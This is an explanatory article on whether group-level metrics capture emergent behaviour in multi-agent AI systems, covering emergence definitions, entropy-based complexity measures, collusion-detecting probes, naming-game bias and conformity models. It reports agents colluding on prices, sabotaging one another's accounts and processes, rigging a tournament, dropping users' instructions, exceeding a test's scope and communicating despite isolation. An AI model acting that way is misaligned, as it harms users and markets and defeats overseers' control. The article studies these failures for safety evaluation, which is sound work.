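# Measuring group behaviour in multi-agent AI systems: what tests of single agents miss and whether new metrics capture it

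## What counts as a group of agents and as emergent behaviour

A multi-agent AI system is a set of AI agents whose outputs can affect one another. An agent here is a language model or other program that acts over several steps with its own instructions, memory and tools. Agents form a group when they influence each other, directly or through a shared environment. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, pointed out that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though those systems will interact in use. A group can behave in ways that none of its members does alone. Researchers have proposed metrics for such behaviour, borrowing from information theory, neuroscience and research on the internal workings of neural networks. How much these metrics add to simpler tests is an open question.

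### How agents affect one another

The most obvious link between agents is a message. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment called Agents of Chaos, in which six agents ran on separate virtual machines and could message each other by chat and email. Unsafe instructions and confusions about identity spread from agent to agent through these channels.

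Agents can also affect one another without exchanging messages. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, gave groups of ten agents a guessing game. Each agent proposes a whole number, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents never see each other's guesses or the size of the group. After each round, they all receive the same feedback, "too high" or "too low". This feedback depends on the sum of the guesses, so each agent's guess influences what all of them guess next.

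A third link is a shared resource. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that agents will meet increasingly often in shared codebases and markets. In one test, Anthropic started three instances of the same Claude model on the same server and told each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. The instances started with no information about each other. Shared resources can also link agents that never run at the same time. In TerraLingua, a simulated society that Najarro and colleagues also review, agents have limited lifespans, and later agents use what earlier ones left behind.

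So a log of messages can miss most of the ways agents in a group affect each other. It is just as easy to infer influence where there is none. Ten agents running on the same model with the same prompt will often act alike without affecting each other, because, as Hammond and colleagues note, correlated decisions can come from a common cause as well as from communication. Changing what one agent does and checking whether the others respond distinguishes the two cases.

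### Three claims behind the word "emergent"

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) acknowledges that "emergence" has no single accepted definition. In work on groups of agents, the term can stand for at least three different claims, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

The weakest claim of emergence is that the group's members don't show the behaviour when tested alone. Hammond and colleagues define emergent behaviour this way and give the example of a termite colony, which builds mounds that no single termite could. The philosopher Mark Bedau calls the bare version of this idea "nominal" emergence. He points out in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* that it covers a great deal, including unsurprising cases such as a circle, which has a shape although its points have none.

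A stronger claim is that nobody could have predicted the group's behaviour from its members. The two claims are easy to confuse. Hammond and colleagues call emergent properties hard to predict "by definition" two pages after defining them, but difficulty of prediction is not part of that definition.

Two pricing programs show the gap. In spring 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two Amazon sellers offering new copies of an out-of-print book on fly development for more than a million dollars each. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen worked out the rules from the daily prices. Once a day, one seller set its price to 0.9983 times its rival's. Some hours later, the rival reset its price to 1.270589 times the first seller's. The more expensive copy peaked at $23,698,655.93 before somebody stepped in.

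Tested alone against a rival whose price stays at $100, one program sets its price at $99.83 and the other at $127.06, and neither changes it again. When the two programs respond to each other, each daily round multiplies both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. At that rate, a $135 book reaches $23.7 million in about 51 days. This price spiral doesn't appear when either program is tested alone, but anyone who knew the two factors could have predicted it by multiplying them.

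Bedau would call the spiral "resultant", meaning that the whole has the property, the parts lack it, and the parts easily explain it. He reserves "weak" emergence for behaviour that follows from the parts in such a complex way that only a step-by-step simulation can derive it. This criterion is more useful than surprise, though it is not precise. Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, object that whether something is unexpected is a matter of individual judgment, and that a result that looks impossible to derive may only be one that nobody has derived yet. Calling AI agents' behaviour "unpredictable" therefore means little until the claimant says which predictor failed and what information it had.

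### Entropy and mutual information

The third claim is about information, and it needs two definitions. Entropy measures uncertainty. If a variable X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, since a guess of "heads" is usually right. A coin with two heads has none.

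Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable removes from the uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains about X once Y is known. Suppose Ann tosses a fair coin out of sight and Ben reports the result. If Ben is always right, his report carries 1 bit about the coin. If he gets it wrong one time in ten, it carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If he ignores Ann and tosses a coin of his own, it carries nothing. The quantity is symmetric, so it cannot show which variable influenced the other, or whether something else drove both.

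Suppose a lamp lights only when two fair coin tosses match. Either coin alone gives 0 bits of information about the lamp, but the two together give 1 bit, which is enough to tell whether it is lit. Researchers use "synergy" for information that sources give only jointly, and "redundancy" for information that each of several sources gives by itself.

*Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a third claim, that the whole carries information about a system's future that no part carries. In the paper's simplest example, every part is a 0 or a 1 and looks like a coin toss at every step. The only regularity is that parity, whether the number of 1s is even or odd, tends to carry over to the next step. If it does so nine times in ten, the current parity gives 0.53 bits of information about the next parity. A single part, or any group missing even one part, gives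 none.

Rosas and colleagues require that the group quantity add no predictive power once the state of every part is known, so "more than the parts" means more than the parts taken separately. Emergent behaviour can also be predictable. Anyone who knows the simple parity rule can forecast the parity as well as chance allows, but to someone who studied the parts one at a time, each would look random.

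Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that researchers should call a system's behaviour emergent only if the parts jointly carry such information about outcomes that matter for the task. This would give people something definite to disagree about, which loose use of the word does not. But the test would exclude the Amazon spiral, which a tester of pricing agents would very much want to catch. The higher-priced seller's price today already determines both prices tomorrow, so the pair together adds no information. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the result also depends on what the analyst takes as the parts, the target and the timescale. It seems safer to use "emergent behaviour" only for what members do not do alone, and to state and test unpredictability and joint information separately.

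Most of these tests need some quantity that describes the group as a whole, such as the total error in Riedl's guessing game. *Large Language Models and Emergence* says that such a quantity must at least compress the details and still predict. In Carroll and Parola's exact version, summarising the system now and running the summary forward should give the same result, at least approximately, as running the full system forward and summarising at the end. Most arbitrary summaries fail this requirement because discarding information usually ruins prediction.

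### Complexity

"Complex" also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. A group is complex when its agents are neither independent nor copies acting in unison. The idea comes from neuroscience, where *A measure for brain complexity* (Tononi, Sporns and Edelman, 1994) proposed a measure that is low when the components are completely independent or completely dependent, and high when small subsets are nearly independent but the whole is not.

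The calculation starts from a quantity called integration, written T here: the sum of the components' separate entropies minus the entropy of their joint state. Independent components have T = 0. In the form that *Neuronal avalanche dynamics and functional connectivity elucidate information propagation in vitro* gives, the complexity of N components is

c = (1/N) Σ [ (k−1)/(N−1) · T(whole) − average T(subsets of size k) ],

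with k running from 2 to N. Each term asks whether subsets of size k are less integrated than they would be if integration grew evenly with size.

Take three agents that each answer 0 or 1, equally often.

| How the three agents behave | T of the whole | T of each pair | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Copies in step | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 |
| Two answer freely, the third answers 1 when they match | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1/6 bit |

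A complexity score is of little use without its formula, because the choice of weights can change which systems it distinguishes. *Generalized decomposition of multivariate information* writes the same measure with weights of k/N instead of (k−1)/(N−1) and does not divide by N. For these three agents, that version gives both the copies and the matching rule 1 bit, so it does not distinguish them.

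"Copies in step" refers to how agents behave. Anthropic's three Claude instances were copies of one model, but they had conflicting orders and no reason to act in step. In Riedl's game, by contrast, agents that all respond to "too low" with the same increase will overshoot, drop back together and keep swinging around the target, so the group succeeds only if its members respond differently.

### Interpretability metrics, probes and detector scores

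A success rate shows how well a task went, while an interpretability metric is a number meant to show how the behaviour came about. With the Amazon sellers, the peak price is an outcome. The ratio of the higher price to the lower one is an interpretability metric because it returned to 1.270589 each time the higher-priced seller reset its price, which revealed that seller's rule. It also suggested a fix, since each seller multiplied the other's price by a fixed factor, and changing either factor so that their product fell below 1 would make prices shrink instead of grow.

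*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) warns that a monitor may label a group's behaviour correctly and still have a poor account of the internal processes that produced it. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) argues that an explanation has to cover the exchanges between agents as well as the overall result, because one agent's output becomes part of what the next agent responds to. The way to find out which exchanges matter is to vary them under controlled conditions. Asking the agents is easier, but Najarro and colleagues caution that a model's account of its own behaviour can be deceptive or incomplete and needs support from other evidence.

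Some of that evidence comes from the models' activations, the intermediate numbers that a neural network's layers compute as it processes a text. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, on activations from labelled examples to recognise a property such as whether the agent is lying. A probe that works shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the model uses that information.

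Probes and other detectors usually give each case a score. One measure of how good the scores are is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If two colluding groups score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless groups score 0.6 and 0.1, the colluding group scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75.

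The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags, and it depends on where the user sets the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the same detector catches one of the two colluding groups and flags one of the two harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 50 per cent. Even a low rate can be a problem when harm is rare, because a rate of 1 per cent over 10,000 harmless runs means about 100 false alarms.

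### The question in testable form

A group-level measure should predict or explain outcomes better than two simpler baselines: the scores that the members earn when tested alone, and a count of how often groups with the same set-up have failed, colluded or finished the job before. Both baselines can be used to predict the outcomes of new runs, and adding the group-level measure should improve those predictions. A measure that does not improve them can still be useful if it helps explain outcomes, by identifying a change to the agents, or to the links between them, that alters the outcome when someone makes it.

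## What tests of one agent at a time leave out

### What developers and governments test now

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing the tests they ran and the results. Most of the tests in the 2026 cards examine a single model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has eight sections on alignment, which is roughly whether the model behaves as its developer intends. They cover matters such as obeying warnings and deceiving users about code. One of the eight, "Unintended Agent-to-agent Communication", concerns other agents. It has parts on "Proactive Searches" and on engaging with messages from outside agents. Judging by their headings, both parts are about how one agent behaves towards others, which is narrower than how a group of agents behaves. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) rates the newer model's capabilities in biology and chemistry,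 cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

Anthropic's latest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are one underlying model with two sets of safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Their card relies partly on an automated audit of the model's behaviour. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. Anthropic then reports the share of transcripts that score 6 or higher, which was 43 per cent for awareness of being tested. This method counts each transcript separately, so the share would be the same whether or not the agents in two suspicious transcripts had acted together.

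Anthropic's documents give some attention to groups. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, goes through the new card section by section and heads one entry "The Anti-Swarm", which suggests at least one test about groups. For the earlier Claude Opus 5, Anthropic listed multi-agent orchestration among its capability tests, next to long context and agentic search. Orchestration tests measure whether a team gets its work done, and a team can do that while misbehaving. An Anthropic risk report discusses collusion in a section titled "Limited opportunity for collusion". An argument from limited opportunity applies only to the set-up it describes, and customers can connect agents in other ways.

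Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) aims to identify the capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks, so its thresholds also apply to a single model. Yet Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card lists "agentic workflows" among the model's uses. xAI has made groups of agents part of its product. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) advertises "multi-agent capabilities" and describes two deployment modes, only one of which is single-agent.

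Government tests can also examine one agent at a time. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 per cent. That rate is for one model and doesn't measure how often several such agents would do this at the same time.

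### Why individual scores do not settle group risk

Using these results to judge a group requires another assumption, usually unstated, that agents which seldom fail alone will seldom fail together. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems interact, treats this as an open scientific problem. Its paper *The Science of Agent Networks* calls for work on how the traits of individual agents produce the behaviour of whole populations, and warns that otherwise "individual-level safeguards may fail to anticipate system-level risks". For example, agents could together resist shutdown or accumulate resources when none of them would do so alone. The paper also calls for models that predict how such properties vary with the number of agents, how much the agents differ and which of them can interact.

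A simple example shows why the assumption fails. Ten agents that each fail 1 per cent of the time when tested alone might fail independently, or their failures might all come from one shared cause, such as a misleading document that all ten read.

| | Independent failures | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of agents that fail | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 9.6% | 1% |
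| Chance that all ten fail | 10⁻²⁰ | 1% |

The individual scores are identical in the two columns, but which column is worse depends on the job. If the ten agents are steps in a chain and one failure ruins the product, independent failures do more damage. If they are inspectors and a fault gets through only when all ten miss it, the shared cause is far worse, even if it is rare. If only one in a hundred of each agent's failures comes from the shared cause, all ten fail together about once in 10,000 runs, compared with once in 10²⁰ if their failures were independent.

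The calculation also assumes that the 1 per cent figure still holds in a group. The testers measured it with no other agents present, but an agent in a group receives messages, half-finished work and obstacles that it never met in the test. Testers therefore need to find out both whether a group's members fail together and whether each one still behaves as it did alone.

### What other agents say

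Moral judgements are convenient for studying the second kind of change, because researchers can put the same dilemma to one model and to several. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues gave six language models standard dilemmas, first to answer alone and then to discuss over several turns in pairs or threes. When a dilemma asked whether to harm one person directly for the benefit of others, all six models found the harm more acceptable after discussion than they had alone. Human groups shift in the same direction, though apparently for a different reason. People in groups become more sensitive to outcomes, whereas the models gave less weight to moral rules or became more impartial between strangers and people they knew.

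A solo score would therefore understate how readily these models accept such harm in a group. The size of the gap depends on the wording. In *MAEBE* (2025), Erisken, Gothard and colleagues asked moral questions in inverted forms and found that the framing considerably changed the answers of both single models and groups. They also found that peer pressure drew group members towards agreement, even with a supervising agent. A fair comparison of solo and group answers has to use the same wording for both. It should also give the lone model as many turns as the group, since further reflection alone could change its answer.

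Other agents can also be wrong, or lie. Anthropic tested this by having a listener make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based on reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so the listener could catch the lies by comparing them. The listener was not told that a source might be unreliable. As the lying rate increased, the Sonnet models' routing accuracy fell to 0.62, while Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85.

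The scouts followed scripts, so this is a single-agent evaluation, even though the agent receives messages from others. Such tests are easy to repeat and isolate one weakness well, but they end when the listener makes its decision. In a real group, a listener that believes a lie may repeat it to others, who then hear it from two sources.

### Facts and work divided between agents

Some tasks have no single-agent version, because no agent has all the information it needs. Suppose four agents must choose between candidates A and B. All four know the same three points in favour of A, and each also knows one point in favour of B that the others don't. Each agent therefore sees three points for A and one for B, but if they pool what they know, B wins by four to three.

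Psychologists use the term "hidden profile" for a group decision in which the facts needed to identify the better option are split among the members. Anthropic ran 400 episodes of this kind per model with groups of four agents, in settings such as hiring and buying property. A single agent that had all the facts and decided alone chose correctly nearly every time. In groups, a majority of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option in about 85 per cent of episodes. Groups of the other models did so in only 17 to 36 per cent, which is worse than deciding by a coin toss. The solo test therefore misses a gap of at least 49 points between Mythos 5 and the other models.

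Making agents more sceptical in general would help them against lying scouts, but it would make them worse at the hidden profile, where the group has to believe a lone member who contradicts what everyone else thinks they know. An agent tuned on one of the two tests could therefore get worse at the other.

It is similarly difficult to measure how well agents divide work. Anthropic had swarms of agents spend twelve hours building a text-based fantasy game in a shared code repository. Agents proposed changes as pull requests, which had to be merged into the main version. In swarms of 80, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but few were merged, often because they conflicted with one another. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, mainly by keeping to their own files. A tester who looked only at the merge rate would have mistaken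 this avoidance for good teamwork. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their changes, but their games were bad, as were those of all the other swarms.

### The habits of copies

Agents that act alike because they are copies of one model can also fail in the same ways. In one of the game-building runs, 18 of 30 agents that came online together gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked another swarm to build something impressive, more than half of the agents chose a ray tracer (a program that renders images by following rays of light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned each other.

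Habits like these do little harm until the agents compete for something. Anthropic also had agents manage queues of jobs on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,000. Checking often makes sense when an agent has the system to itself, and a test of one agent could well reward it.

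These examples probably exaggerate the problem for mixed groups. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. Operators can rely less on multiplying individual failure rates as a deployment gets closer to many copies of one model with the same prompt.

### Agents that cooperate too well, or fight

Coordination can benefit the agents involved while harming everyone else. Anthropic ran a pricing game in which three to eight agents acted as sellers with identical wholesale costs, each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, the agents explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still colluded by using the public listings to match each other's prices to the penny. This behaviour can't show up when an agent is tested alone, because it has no rival to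 match. It may also not show up in an average over the whole market, because the buyers' losses offset the sellers' gains.

By contrast, the three Claude instances with conflicting orders to rewrite one program turned on each other, though none of the orders was harmful. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to disable each other's accounts, kill each other's processes in a loop and plant code disguised as another agent's. Over 120 runs per model, 98 per cent of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce, while most of the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 runs ended by force or never settled.

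Even the 98 per cent figure should be interpreted with care. In some Mythos runs, one agent locked the others out, then reversed course and agreed to a truce. A score based on the final state would count such a run as peaceful. In several other runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute by holding a tournament to see which version of the program performed best. The agent writing in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents then dropped their users' instructions, although no user had asked for that outcome.

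People can deliberately exploit what single-agent tests miss. The Cooperative AI Foundation cites work by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showing that adversaries can misuse combinations of models that are each safe alone. Agents can also combine their abilities during a test when nobody intended them to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to be isolated from one another during a cybersecurity benchmark, had found a way to communicate and achieved things together that they could not have achieved alone.

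### Are group failures just individual errors?

These cases may not be typical. Perhaps most failures in groups of agents in use are ordinary mistakes by one agent, which better single-agent tests would catch.

The best-known evidence comes from labelled traces, which are complete records of runs in which someone has marked what went wrong. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Cemri, Pan and colleagues, expert annotators read about 150 traces from several popular multi-agent systems and identified 14 types of failure. Their agreement on the labels reached 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers applied the scheme more widely, a little over two-fifths of the failures came from how people had specified and designed the system, roughly a third from breakdowns between agents, and the rest from poor checking of the result.

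This gives the sceptic plenty of support, because the largest category includes repeating a finished step and ignoring the task's instructions, both of which a lone agent can do. Even the category for breakdowns between agents includes cases where an agent's actions don't match its stated reasoning, which can happen with only one agent. On the other hand, poor checking is not in that category, although it often means that one agent approved another's bad work. So "roughly a third" is not a reliable estimate of the share of failures that require a group.

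In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues went further and tried to trace each failure to a single agent. They collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, and annotators marked the agent and step responsible for each failure. The responsible step was the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The annotators' ability to do this seems to support the sceptic, but the responsible agent and step are difficult to identify from the log. The best automated method identified the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the right step only 14.2 per cent of the time.

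Some apparent group effects shrink when the comparison is fair. Anthropic set 45 communicating agents to search open-source software for security flaws and compared them with agents working separately. The swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes), and the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The swarm therefore found about three times as many flaws per token, but roughly half of them lay outside the core directories to which Anthropic had confined the separate agents. Inside those directories, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw, so most of the swarm's apparent efficiency advantage came from having more places to look. The swarm did search differently, as only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of findings.

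An error can belong to one agent and still be invisible when that agent is tested alone. If one of the four agents choosing between A and B keeps quiet about its point in B's favour, an annotator can reasonably blame that agent, because speaking up would have changed the result. Yet the same agent, tested alone with all the facts, chooses B nearly every time. Its fault is withholding information from other agents, which can't show up in a test without them. Tracing a failure to a single step doesn't show that testing the agent alone would have caught it, because under the definition that Zhang and colleagues use, a step can count as responsible even when the mistake was a reaction to something another agent said.

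A tester can sort many of these cases by rerunning the agent that made the decisive mistake on its part of the task, with accurate information in place of the other agents' messages. If the agent goes wrong as often as before, the sceptic is right about that failure, and fixing the agent will help more than a new metric for the group.

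## Predicting a group from tests of its members

A tester can sometimes predict what a group will do without running it. The tester puts one agent in each situation the group could create for it, records how often it makes each choice, and calculates what would happen if many agents that choose at those rates interacted. To be worth using, a group-level measure has to improve on this prediction, which is much harder than improving on an ordinary score from testing one agent alone.

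### How a slight preference becomes a consensus

Suppose agents choose between two words, A and B, and a share x of them currently chooses A. In each round, every agent looks at three choices picked at random from the previous round and adopts the majority. It adopts A if all three are A, which has probability x³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3x²(1 − x). The share choosing A therefore changes from one round to the next by the rule

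x → x³ + 3x²(1 − x) = 3x² − 2x³.

If 55 per cent of first choices are A, the share choosing A over the next eight rounds rises to 57.5, 61.1, 66.4, 73.7, 82.9, 92.3, 98.3 and 99.9 per cent. Someone who tested only an agent's first choice would call the agent nearly neutral, even though almost every agent in the group ends up choosing A.

The rule has fixed points at 0, ½ and 1, where the share stays unchanged. The one at ½ is unstable because each round multiplies a small deviation from it by about 1.5. The other two are stable because small deviations from them shrink. The group therefore moves away from ½ and ends at 0 or 1.

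The formula describes a very large group. In a small group, chance can produce a majority against the option each agent favours. If 11 agents each choose A with probability 0.55, A has the majority of first choices only 63 per cent of the time. With 1,001 agents, it has the majority more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The outcome can therefore be much less certain in a small group than in a large one, even when the agents are the same.

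### The naming game

Language models follow a more complicated rule, but researchers can measure it. Much of this work uses the naming game, in which two randomly paired agents each pick a name without seeing the other's choice, and both score points if the names match. There is no reward for agreement across the whole group. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, later published in *Science Advances*), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 language-model agents play this game. The groups settled on a shared name, and some names won more often than others even when single agents showed no preference on their first choice. This is collective bias, a group's tendency to settle on one of several equally good options more often than its members' first choices imply.

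The bias came from how agents responded to their history. In one case with two names, M and Q, agents had no clear preference in either of their first two choices. They almost always repeated a name that had just matched and dropped one that had not. In their third choice, after one pair of failed rounds, agents chose M with probability 0.848. After the same history with M and Q swapped, they chose Q with probability only 0.451. The two figures would be equal if the labels made no difference. Asymmetries like this make one name more likely to match, and each match makes agents more likely to repeat it.

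Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, turned this observation into a method of prediction. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B (a Qwen model), all older than today's leading models. Every agent in a group ran on the same model. In each round, two agents each chose a word from the same pair. The study used eleven pairs that earlier research had linked to stereotypes, such as {man, woman} and {White, African}. Both agents gained 100 points if their words matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered both players' words and the points from its last five rounds. The prompt did not mention that the agent belonged to a group.

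### From one agent's choices to a group's outcome

With two words, a round can go four ways for an agent, because it and its partner each choose one of two. An agent that has played h rounds can thus have any of 4^h histories, and a memory of up to five rounds has

1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365

possible states, counting the empty one. That is few enough to test them all.

For each state, Flint and colleagues gave the model the matching prompt and read the scores, called logits, that it assigned to the two words as its next output. If the scores are a and b, the probability of the first word is

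P = e^(a/T) / (e^(a/T) + e^(b/T)),

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. At the temperature of 0.5 used here, a word whose score is 0.5 higher than the other's gets a probability of 73 per cent. The result is a table of 1,365 probabilities that stands in for the model. A live group of 1,000 agents makes 2,000 choices in a single round, so building the table takes about as many model calls as one round of live play.

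Simulated agents then play the game by looking up their memory state in the table and drawing a word at random with the listed probability. For very large groups, an equation can replace the simulation. Let x_k be the share of agents in memory state k. Then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j),

where P_k(i, j) is the chance that an agent in state i moves to state k after playing an agent in state j. The first term removes agents from state k as they play another round, and the double sum adds those who arrive there from every possible pairing. Physicists call this a mean-field equation, because each agent meets the average of the whole group instead of particular neighbours.

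Its main fixed points are the two consensus states, in which every agent remembers only one word. In a 2025 preprint, Flint and colleagues tested whether each consensus would last by calculating how a small deviation from it changes over time. Deviations die out if the largest eigenvalue is negative and grow if it is positive. For Llama and the pair {straight, gay}, this value is +0.255 for consensus on "straight" and −0.060 for consensus on "gay", so only consensus on "gay" can last. For GPT-4o and {White, African}, both values are negative, so either consensus would last, and which one a large group reaches depends on where it starts. For Llama and {less, more}, both are positive, and large groups never settle.

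### What happened at different group sizes

In groups of 24, interaction changed the agents' initial preferences in three ways. It amplified some, such as the preference for "Mexican" over "American", which was stronger in groups than in single agents. It created others, such as a preference for "African" over "White", which single agents did not have. It also reversed some. Llama and GPT-4o agents leaned towards "straight" on their first choice, but their groups tended to settle on "gay".

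First choices predicted these outcomes poorly. For the pair {her, his}, the four models had nearly identical initial preferences, yet groups of Qwen and Phi agents converged on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his". Flint and colleagues also compared the results with a standard naming-game model whose agents have a fixed preference that ignores history. Like the majority rule above, that model can amplify an existing preference but can't create or reverse one.

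Group size also mattered. Llama's reversal on {straight, gay} appeared only in groups of six or more, so a tester who ran only pairs or groups of four would have missed it. For GPT-4o and {White, African}, larger groups settled on the favoured word more reliably.

| Agents in the group | Runs reaching consensus that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

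The reason is the same as for the majority rule. In a small group, whichever word gets ahead by luck quickly fills everyone's memory, but in a large group luck averages out and the asymmetry in the agents' responses decides the result. The size at which the outcome becomes certain ranged from two agents, for Llama with the word pair {short, tall}, to about 10,000, for Qwen with {Black, White}. In a summary published by City St George's, the London university where Flint works, the researchers advise testing a range of group sizes because behaviour can change qualitatively as the group grows.

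These figures come from simulated agents using the tables, so the 100 per cent at 1,000 agents is a prediction. Checks against live models were smaller. For Phi-4 with a three-round memory, the preprint compares the table with 1,000 live answers in each of 64 memory states and finds a significant difference in four, when about three would be expected by chance. It also compares predicted group outcomes with 20 or 50 live runs at each group size, for three combinations of model and word pair, and finds close agreement. With 20 runs, though, a measured share can easily be off by ten percentage points, so these checks would detect only large errors in the predictions.

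### What a test of one agent can include

A single-agent test with an empty memory can't reveal collective bias, because it measures only the agent's first choice. The 1,365 prompts are also a single-agent evaluation, since no other agent responds to them, but they give the agent different histories. It is reasonable to infer, though Flint and colleagues don't go this far, that one agent's responses to these histories largely predict what the group will do in this game. The bias is still emergent in the sense that agents without a history don't show it.

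This sets a demanding standard for a new metric. Detecting a drift towards "African" in groups of 100 GPT-4o agents adds little, because the table already gives that outcome a 98 per cent probability. A metric would add more if it could identify early which runs will fall in the other 2 per cent, or if it worked where nobody can build such a table.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) question whether the naming game shows agents forming conventions. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, they argue that the results of Ashery and colleagues look just like those of models drawing on what they learned about such games in training. Ashery and colleagues answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the strength and direction of the bias differ between models, which a memorised solution would not easily explain.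 The dispute matters less for prediction, because the table records how a model responds whether or not the response comes from memory. It matters more for applying the results to a task the model has never read about.

In the title of Flint and colleagues' paper, "misalignment" means a mismatch between what agents prefer at first and what their group settles on. The researchers distinguish this from a departure from human values.

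### Groups that stay where they start

The naming game begins with empty memories, but many real groups begin with opinions already in place. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied this case with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. They showed an agent a list of what all the others supported and asked which opinion it wanted to support. Let m be the share supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second, so that it runs from −1 to 1. For almost all models and opinions, the chance that the agent picked the first opinion fitted the curve

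P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

Here tanh is a function that rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1, β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h measures its own bias.

A large group is steady when m = tanh[β(m + h)]. If β is above 1 and the bias is small enough, this equation has two stable solutions, one with the bias and one against it. The limit on the bias is

|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

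where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, the limit is about 0.27. An agent with β = 2 and h = 0.1 picks the first opinion 60 per cent of the time when the others are evenly split. Yet a group of such agents that starts with nearly everyone on the other side will stay there, with about 97 per cent supporting the opinion that its members individually disfavour.

De Marzo and colleagues tested the limit by starting groups with 95 per cent of agents on the disfavoured side, using 20 opinion pairs for each model. The formula correctly separated the groups that stayed there from those that returned to their preferred opinion. Groups running Google's Gemma 3 27B always returned to favouring renewable energy over fossil fuels, but could stay stuck on the disfavoured side of a question about gender. More than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs tested on that model fell within the range where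 a group can get stuck.

A prediction therefore needs the group's starting position as well as its members' responses, and even then it may only be a probability. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that every population tested concentrated on or near either the goal that the controls encouraged or the one with the highest reward. When the two incentives were about equal, the run's random seed determined which goal prevailed. These results contradict a common assumption in mean-field models, that misbehaviour in a population rises smoothly as the reward for it grows. A tester who relies on that assumption could raise the reward in small steps, see no change, and then find that the whole group switches to misbehaviour at the next step.

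### Agents with different numbers of contacts

In the experiments described so far, every agent could meet or see every other. On a real network, some agents have three contacts and others have a hundred, and this difference alone can make a prediction inaccurate. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, simulated social networks of 1,000 agents, all running on the small model Mistral 7B. Each agent saw a political post and how many of its contacts had shared it, then decided whether to share it too.

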